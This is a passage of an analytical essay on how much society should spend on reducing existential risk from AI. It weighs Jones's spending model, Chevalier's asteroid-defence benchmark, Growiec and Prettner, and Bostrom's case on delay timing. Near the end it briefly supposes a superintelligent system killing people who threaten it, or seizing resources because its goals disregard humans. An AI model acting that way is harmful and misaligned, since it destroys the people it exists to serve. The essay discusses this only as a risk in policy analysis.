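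Shulman and Thornley suggested that smaller countries share the cost. In the paper, they give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth it for a group of countries that split the bill. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Shulman and Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where cost-benefit analysis favoured American action even if no other country joined. The AI work resembles that case much more than the trillion-dollar measure does, since the benefits to the United States would exceed the cost even if it paid for all of the work itself.

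Ord also defended appeals to future generations. He said that politicians may lead voters as well as follow them, and that these appeals can move people who find cost-benefit analysis boring. Shulman and Thornley mostly agreed. They propose a limit on what governments should fund, and advocates can use any honest argument for a policy within that limit. But they still thought it would be wrong, as well as impractical, to impose very large costs that citizens don't want to pay.

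### What citizens would pay for others

Shulman and Thornley would base the limit on citizens' altruistic willingness to pay as well as their self-interest. Altruistic willingness to pay is the amount people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. They think longtermists should try to raise this amount by persuading people to care more about the distant future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for anyone now alive. The main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild.

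American agencies have done something similar. The Justice Department once considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. It noted that even a few pennies each would justify the rule.

Economists' standard objection to counting altruism is that people who care about their neighbours' safety usually care about their neighbours' taxes too, so an analyst who counts only the concern for safety will recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't be paying for the refuges, so altruists have no cost to them to consider. That seems right for refuges, but it wouldn't hold for a measure against AI risk whose benefits go mainly to other living taxpayers.

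Nobody knows whether people would pay the $5. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Opinions that shift this much with prompting may be easy to change, as longtermists hope, but they are a poor basis for a budget. The $5 payments would also total only about 4% of the programme's $40 billion a year.

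## Jones's model of how much to spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large the budget for reducing AI's existential risk should be, whereas Shulman and Thornley checked whether one programme was worth its cost. He concludes that the United States should probably spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people place no value on future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

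Jones set out the full model in a March 2025 draft, and slides from August give the same summary results. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), makes the same main claim, except that it compares Covid-19 with the risks experts expect from AI over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

### The Covid-19 benchmark

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost the country about 4% of GDP. Jones compares this sacrifice with the disease's mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

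Jones gives the comparison little weight and admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison also omits how many deaths the precautions prevented, because the 0.3% died despite them. With GDP of $85,000 per person, 4% is $3,400 each. If the precautions saved another 0.3% of the population, they cost about $1.1 million per life, far less than the VSL that Jones uses. If they saved 0.03%, they cost $11 million per life, slightly more than that VSL.

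The VSL gives a better starting point. At a fixed price, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, which comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year if spread over twenty years. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk.

### The spending rule

In the model, a typical person has income y. She spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. She does this for one period of T years, and at the end of it a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). She chooses x to maximise:

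u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the utility of consumption, V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts the future. She should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar costs her as much as it brings:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into a rule for s, the share of income that she spends on safety:

**s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

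Jones measures the effectiveness of spending as an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He expresses the value of life in years of consumption, which comes to about 180 years with a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000.

For a rough estimate, Jones multiplies values he considers low, 0.01 × 1% × 180, and gets 1.8% of GDP. The effectiveness of 0.01 does seem low, since doubling the budget would only reduce a 1% risk to about 0.993%.

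The rule has the same form as the one derived from Parson's criticism of Posner. An error in any of the three factors changes the answer by the same proportion. An effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1% would also give 1.8%.

### The risk function

To get beyond the rough case, Jones has to say how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumes:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)**

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, so even infinite spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how quickly their spending works.

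Since α is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety. He calls this share ξ, which makes αN equal to −T × ln(1 − ξ). At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%.

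| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
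| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making spending more effective at reducing AI risk can raise or lower the optimal amount. When spending reduces risk only slightly, less of it is worthwhile, but when it is very effective, a smaller budget removes most of the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The starting risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, ξ between 0 and 0.99, the VSL between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the risk arrives between 5 and 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

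The 65.1% reflects the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data on which to base the ranges for risk or effectiveness. It is therefore not a 65.1% probability that spending 1% of GDP is right.

### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it brings. With no spending, each extra unit of x lowers the risk by αNφδ₀, so the condition is:

αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y) < 1

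For small ξ, αN is close to ξT. The rest of the left-hand side is the person's willingness to pay (WTP) to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. So the condition is approximately:

**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

In the baseline, the person has 30 of her 40 remaining years left when the risk arrives. Together with discounting, this lowers the value of her life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. WTP is then 1% × ½ × 120, or 0.6. The left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so Jones finds that she should spend.

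The left-hand side falls to 0.6 if either the removable share or the effectiveness of money is five times lower, and to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1%. The best budget is zero in each case. The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI is even lower, about 0.05% per decade, so the best budget is also zero with that estimate and Jones's other inputs.

Jones's risk function shouldn't be taken too literally, because it makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth. Real spending usually starts with the cheapest ways to reduce risk, and a few of those could be worth funding even if a huge budget is not.

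### Ten years of spending

The baseline result of 15.8% doesn't fit Jones's own figure for willingness to pay. He calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

The draft appears to mix units. A period in the model lasts ten years, and the person gives up part of her consumption in each of those years. The value of life is 180 years of consumption, so it should be entered as 18 ten-year periods. The draft enters it as 180, and so compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

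Calculating in dollars leads to the same conclusion. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs a person about $88,000. This lowers her risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million, and less after discounting.

The next table repeats the calculation with all ten years of cost included and the other baseline inputs unchanged.

| Starting risk over ten years | Jones's formula | With ten years of cost |
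|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The correction is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% is the optimal spending for a 10% risk. For risks below about 2.4%, optimal spending is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would probably also give zero, because their starting risks never exceed 2%. The AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5% doesn't support Jones's result, because it covers a century and the table covers a decade. Before using Jones's percentages, readers would need to check how the published chapter counts the years.

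This weakens the case for spending several per cent of GDP, but it doesn't show that present spending is high enough. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a VSL of $10 million, Jones's rough calculation still justifies spending a total of $1,000 per American, or $340 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP.

### What the money would buy

The recommended amount of spending depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones says only that his rough value "seems plausible", and he offers no evidence for the baseline value of ξ.

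Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones. They guess that up to $400 billion would cut risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, while in Jones's baseline the same money would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The programmes are not identical, since Shulman and Thornley's also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but the gap is large enough to determine whether the spending is worthwhile. At $10 million per American life, a cut of 0.1 points is worth $3.4 trillion before discounting, far more than the $400 billion cost, while a cut of 0.005 points is worth $170 billion, less than half the cost.

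Current spending is a tiny fraction of any of these sums. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of organisations that give money to AI safety, lists grants of roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected grants of about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, would provide more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the entries are estimates, some money appears twice, and the list leaves out governments' and AI companies' own spending.

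| | Amount a year | Multiple of expected 2026 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected grants, 2026 | $1.8 billion | 1 |
| Jones's rough case, spread over ten years | $34 billion | 19 |
| A third of 1% of GDP | $100 billion | 56 |
| 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 170 |
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% of GDP | $4.9 trillion | 2,700 |

In his slides, Jones calls the $100 billion "straightforward to justify". It is not straightforward to justify at his baseline effectiveness once we count all ten years of cost, though it could easily be if the first measures work much better than the curve assumes.

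The field almost certainly could not absorb 1% of GDP in research grants within a few years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. Even if that number has tripled, 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, would come to about $260 million per person. Most of the early money would go toward bidding up salaries.

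Spending on safety research could grow faster through computing power than through hiring. Jones had asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for this research. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Gan asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from the research on stronger models. In the model, it should come from customers if finishing that research would free a lot of computing power for them, because delaying it would then hurt customers a lot. Otherwise, some should come from the research on stronger models too.

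In Gan's scenario, taking computing power from customers, most heavily in the early months, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. If that is roughly right, spending reduces risk far more than Jones assumes. But Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they can't establish how well safety research works.

Society could also give up 1% of GDP without hiring anybody, by developing AI more slowly, which Jones lists among the possible strategies. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid-19 was likewise mostly lost business rather than spending.

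### Chevalier's asteroids

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) writes in *Existential AI risk* that Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, seems "incontrovertible". But she doubts that his benchmarks show what people would pay. Road accidents and Covid-19 kill some people, not everyone, so Jones has to assume that extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Spending on vaccines or safer cars also mostly protects the people who pay for it, while a country that prevented extinction would protect everyone else as well.

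Chevalier therefore looks for a danger more like AI and chooses asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting them began in 2015. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of an asteroid that was big enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth. Chevalier estimates American spending over the decade at less than $2 billion, plus about $300 million in 2025, and generously rounds the total up to $3 billion.

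NASA's figures give a yearly chance of about 1 in 700,000 of an impact that might end civilisation, and 1 in 20,000 of a smaller one that causes mass casualties locally. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so it faces 2% of the risk from smaller impacts. Chevalier guesses that the programme has halved the danger.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to the US without the programme | 1/700,000 + 2% × 1/20,000 | 2.4 in a million |
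| Cut over ten years | 2.4 in a million × ½ × 10 | 12 in a million |
| Expected American lives saved | 12 in a million × 340 million | about 4,100 |
| Cost per life | $3 billion ÷ 4,100 | about $0.75 million |

Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Americans paid about $9 each for protection worth about $90 by that benchmark.

Europe's follow-up mission to the same asteroid cost about $398 million over several years. On a generous count, the European Union spends half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, roughly in line with its lower incomes. Other countries spend almost nothing, although a large impact would kill their citizens too.

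The $0.75 million figure is rough even as a description of American policy. The calculation counts a city-sized strike as killing all 340 million Americans. Excluding those strikes raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life, while counting foreign lives lowers it to around $50,000.

Chevalier also has to assume constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion would buy as much safety as the first. A government that valued lives at $7.5 million would then have kept spending, so stopping early implies a lower value. If the first telescopes and the test mission bought more safety per dollar than further spending would, the low cost per life would show only that Americans got a bargain. Chevalier accepts that diminishing returns would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is low.

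### A wrong valuation, or too little spending?

Chevalier offers several explanations for the gap. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths in it. They may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a budget suits a one-in-a-million danger. Or governments may be free-riding on others' spending because they will share the benefit anyway.

The asteroid figures alone can't show which explanation is right, but too little spending seems much more likely than a wrong valuation. For the valuation to explain the whole gap, a person would have to mind her own death only a tenth as much when everyone else dies with her. Being spared bereavement might be worth something to her, but hardly that much. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Respondents didn't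 have to pay for the defence, but they don't seem indifferent to the risk.

Free-riding would keep spending low however much people value their lives. Jones's model leaves it out because everyone in the model pays the same share at the same time. Suppose his effectiveness figure refers to the world's GDP, and a country with a quarter of that GDP pays alone, so that each 1% of its income buys a quarter as much safety. Even in Jones's formula, without the correction for ten years of cost, the country's optimal spending falls from 15.8% of its GDP to about 1.5%.

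Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because AI brings large and immediate profits, while nobody earns money by leaving an asteroid alone. If the United States paid for alignment research, other countries could use the results for free. If it restricted its own companies, others might speed up and undo part of the benefit. Jones told Gilson that the companies face the same problem. Each one reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing.

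What governments have spent on asteroid defence therefore shows fairly well what they will do unprompted, but it is a poor measure of what safety is worth. Chevalier notes that the US government kept its planetary-defence spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. She wants research on institutions that could get countries to pay, which looks more useful than another estimate of the value of a statistical life.

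### Other responses

Growiec and Prettner use a different method from Jones and get even larger numbers. They ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to make advanced AI certainly safe. With a 3% discount rate, 30% yearly growth and a utility function that favours taking risks for growth, the planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner call present underinvestment "colossal".

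Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because with growth at 30% a year, people would be back at today's level in about seven years. The value of life is also extremely high, since the results imply that life stays better than death until consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's level, or little more than a dollar a year for an American. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, that point is an eighth of normal consumption when η is 2.

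More importantly, Growiec and Prettner calculate only what removing the risk would be worth. Their model has no term for how much risk each dollar removes, so their figures are an upper limit on spending. The gap between that limit and current budgets would be the same even if safety research didn't reduce the risk.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones and Chevalier at the same conference, thinks the only way anyone now has to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. He is sure this won't happen, because AI is worth too much. He finds some comfort in that value, because the usual fear, as he describes it, is that a superintelligent system would kill people because they threaten its existence, and people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable to them.

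This argument answers only one version of the danger. In the case that Growiec and Prettner consider most obvious, the system takes the energy and materials that people need because its goals give people no weight, not because it feels threatened. How much people value the system then makes no difference. Gans is more persuasive about the cost of slowing down. In Jones's model, society buys safety with money while AI keeps making everyone richer, but a slowdown would postpone some of those riches.

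## When prevention delays the benefits of AI

Safety research costs money. A rule that slows AI down may also cost lives, because some people will die during the delay whom AI medicine would have saved. Cost-benefit analysis should value those deaths at the same VSL as the deaths the rule prevents:

**net benefit of a delay = V × (Δp × N − D) − output forgone**

D is the number of deaths that AI medicine would have prevented if the rule hadn't delayed it. V multiplies both these deaths and the deaths from the catastrophe, so unless the forgone output is large, the choice of VSL changes the size of the net benefit but not whether it is positive. An analyst who counts the catastrophe but leaves out D repeats the turbine problem on the opposite side of the cost-benefit comparison.

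### Faster growth against a risk to everyone

Before Jones modelled spending on AI safety, he asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. The numbers here come from his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). The journal version is Jones (2024).

In his first model, an AI raises consumption by a share g each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until:

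**v(c) = g ÷ δ**

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today, as in the Covid-19 calculation. If the AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never switch it on. At a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

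When society should stop using AI depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function. With γ at 1, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

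His second model has a single extinction risk, at the start. A planner can either do without AI, with 2% growth and 1% of people dying each year, or adopt it and immediately expose everyone to that risk. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
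| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ at 2, the average American is already six sevenths of the way to that limit, so even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain without the risk from AI.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. At the model's 1% discount rate, that raises the value of a life from 50 years to 67, and a planner would accept a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange. With γ at 2, halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from longer lives.

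A planner who discounts the future less accepts less risk if AI only makes people richer, but much more if it also lengthens their lives. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% without the health gain, but raises it from 30% to 91% with it. The increase is partly because Jones counts people not yet born, and if the birth rate is unchanged, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He shows that even if the number of births stays constant instead and lifespans double, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk.

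Jones describes his results as neither predictive nor prescriptive, according to Stanford GSB Insights' *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024). The second model also compares only adopting AI now with never adopting it, and Jones notes that waiting while safety work lowers the risk may be best.

*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) added a six-month pause to the first model. The AI brought 30% growth, and the pause cut its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only when the curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. It then raised the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27%. In other cases, the pause lowered that value by around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that code, so those results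 should not be used.

### The value of a year of life

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and conclude that far less risk is acceptable. They use a 3% discount rate and assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may cause immediate extinction.

| Curvature | Largest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%. The paper also finds that, with a curvature of 1.5, certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over.

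At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is about 4,000 times as large as in Growiec and Prettner's, even though the growth gained is slower. This is mainly because the value of life is much higher in Growiec and Prettner's model. They value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5 and about 47,000 at 2, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the lower of their two values is $17 million per year of life, which is more than US agencies use for a whole life. Jones's figures are much closer to what people actually pay for safety.

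Growiec and Prettner also leave out health and count only gains in consumption. Even with a more ordinary value of life, their model would therefore understate how much risk is worth taking for an AI that cured diseases.

### Delay from the standpoint of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts health at the centre. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if:

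(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as one next year. At a 3% discount rate, which HHS uses to value life-years, the limit falls to 44%. The limit also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, but most proposals to slow AI would postpone the launch.

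Bostrom also models cases in which waiting makes AI safer but people keep dying in the meantime. In the simplest of these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety work progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, but it can shorten it if life after AI would be much better than life today.

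These models overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people have 40 years left on average. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is 62 million, or 0.8% of the world's population, based on his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, his assumptions imply that waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. With the actual death rate, about 0.5 points would be enough.

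The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system becomes capable of superintelligence but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development before that point to leave time for the pause.

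### A one-year delay

Suppose a rule delays advanced AI by one year and makes an event that would kill all 8 billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely. That saves 8 million expected lives. Suppose also that AI medicine would have prevented 3 million deaths in that year. The delay then saves a net 5 million expected lives. At $3.3 million each, the income-scaled world average from the earlier pandemic example, those lives are worth $16.5 trillion. The delay would fail the cost-benefit test only if the world lost more than that in output.

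Leaving output aside, the two sides balance when AI medicine would have prevented 8 million deaths, or 13% of all the deaths in a year. But a catastrophe kills people of all ages, while most patients are old. Counting years of life instead of lives, the balance is at:

**D = Δp × N × (years lost per catastrophe victim ÷ years gained per patient)**

| Years lost per victim | Years gained per patient | Deaths prevented at which the sides balance | Share of a year's deaths |
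|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 32 million | 52% |
| 40 | 20 | 16 million | 26% |
| 40 | 40 | 8 million | 13% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 8 million | 13% |

The first row is the most plausible for ordinary progress against cancer and heart disease. In that row, a delay would lose more years of life than it saved only if AI medicine prevented more than half of the world's deaths in its first year.

The last row uses Bostrom's rejuvenated patients. If the treatments give each patient 1,400 years, a catastrophe would take the same 1,400 years from everyone else, so the balance returns to 8 million deaths. An analyst who counted 1,400 years for each patient but only 40 for each catastrophe victim would put the balance at about 230,000 deaths and badly overstate the case for speed.

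Treatments that powerful would probably prevent far more than 8 million deaths a year. If they prevented all 62 million, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.78 percentage points, and the rule in the example would cause nearly eight deaths for each one it prevented.

The balance also differs between people. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. Even if AI medicine would remove that chance entirely, she gains slightly from a one-year delay that cuts her risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An 80-year-old has around a 5% chance of dying this year, so the same delay would leave him much worse off. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed, because the old and sick have less time to wait and the poor have more to gain.

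### Lost or only postponed?

Supporters of a delay can argue that the benefits of AI medicine are speculative and would only be postponed. They have a good point about the first year. Even Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. A rule on the most powerful models could also exempt specialised medical AI. If those tools would produce most of the new drugs anyway, D is small.

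But people who die during the delay never get the treatment. Slow trials don't remove this loss either, because a delay at the start can push back every later stage. Suppose AI medicine would prevent 1 million deaths in its first year, rising to 40 million a year by its fourth.

| Year | Deaths prevented without the delay | With a one-year delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
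| 2 | 5 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| 3 | 20 million | 5 million | 15 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 5 and after | 40 million | 40 million | 0 |
| Total | | | 40 million |

The one-year delay leads to 40 million more deaths, although AI medicine would have prevented only 1 million deaths in the first year. An analyst who used the first-year figure for D would approve the rule, but one who used the total would reject it unless each patient would have gained only a few years of life. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if medical researchers used the extra year to prepare trials and then caught up.

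Opponents of a delay can call the risk speculative too. No data support the 0.1-point cut in risk, and Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse. Developers might move to less cautious countries or to military projects, or computing power might accumulate and cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. If a delay raises the risk, Δp is negative, and the rule causes deaths both by postponing AI's benefits and by making a catastrophe more likely.

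Trials will show within a few years how well AI-designed drugs work, but nobody can observe whether a rule has cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a government can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, though too late for anyone who has died in the meantime.

Other critics reject the terms of the comparison. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader said the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems and had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that he doesn't see the standpoint of living people as the whole truth, but thinks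 it could be part of a more complex view.

That standpoint is close to the one governments already use, since the VSL measures what living people would pay. But it can still justify a delay. Even if AI medicine could prevent every death, a three-month pause would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points to save more lives than the delay lost. A pause just before deployment, when researchers could test the finished system, seems most likely to achieve that.
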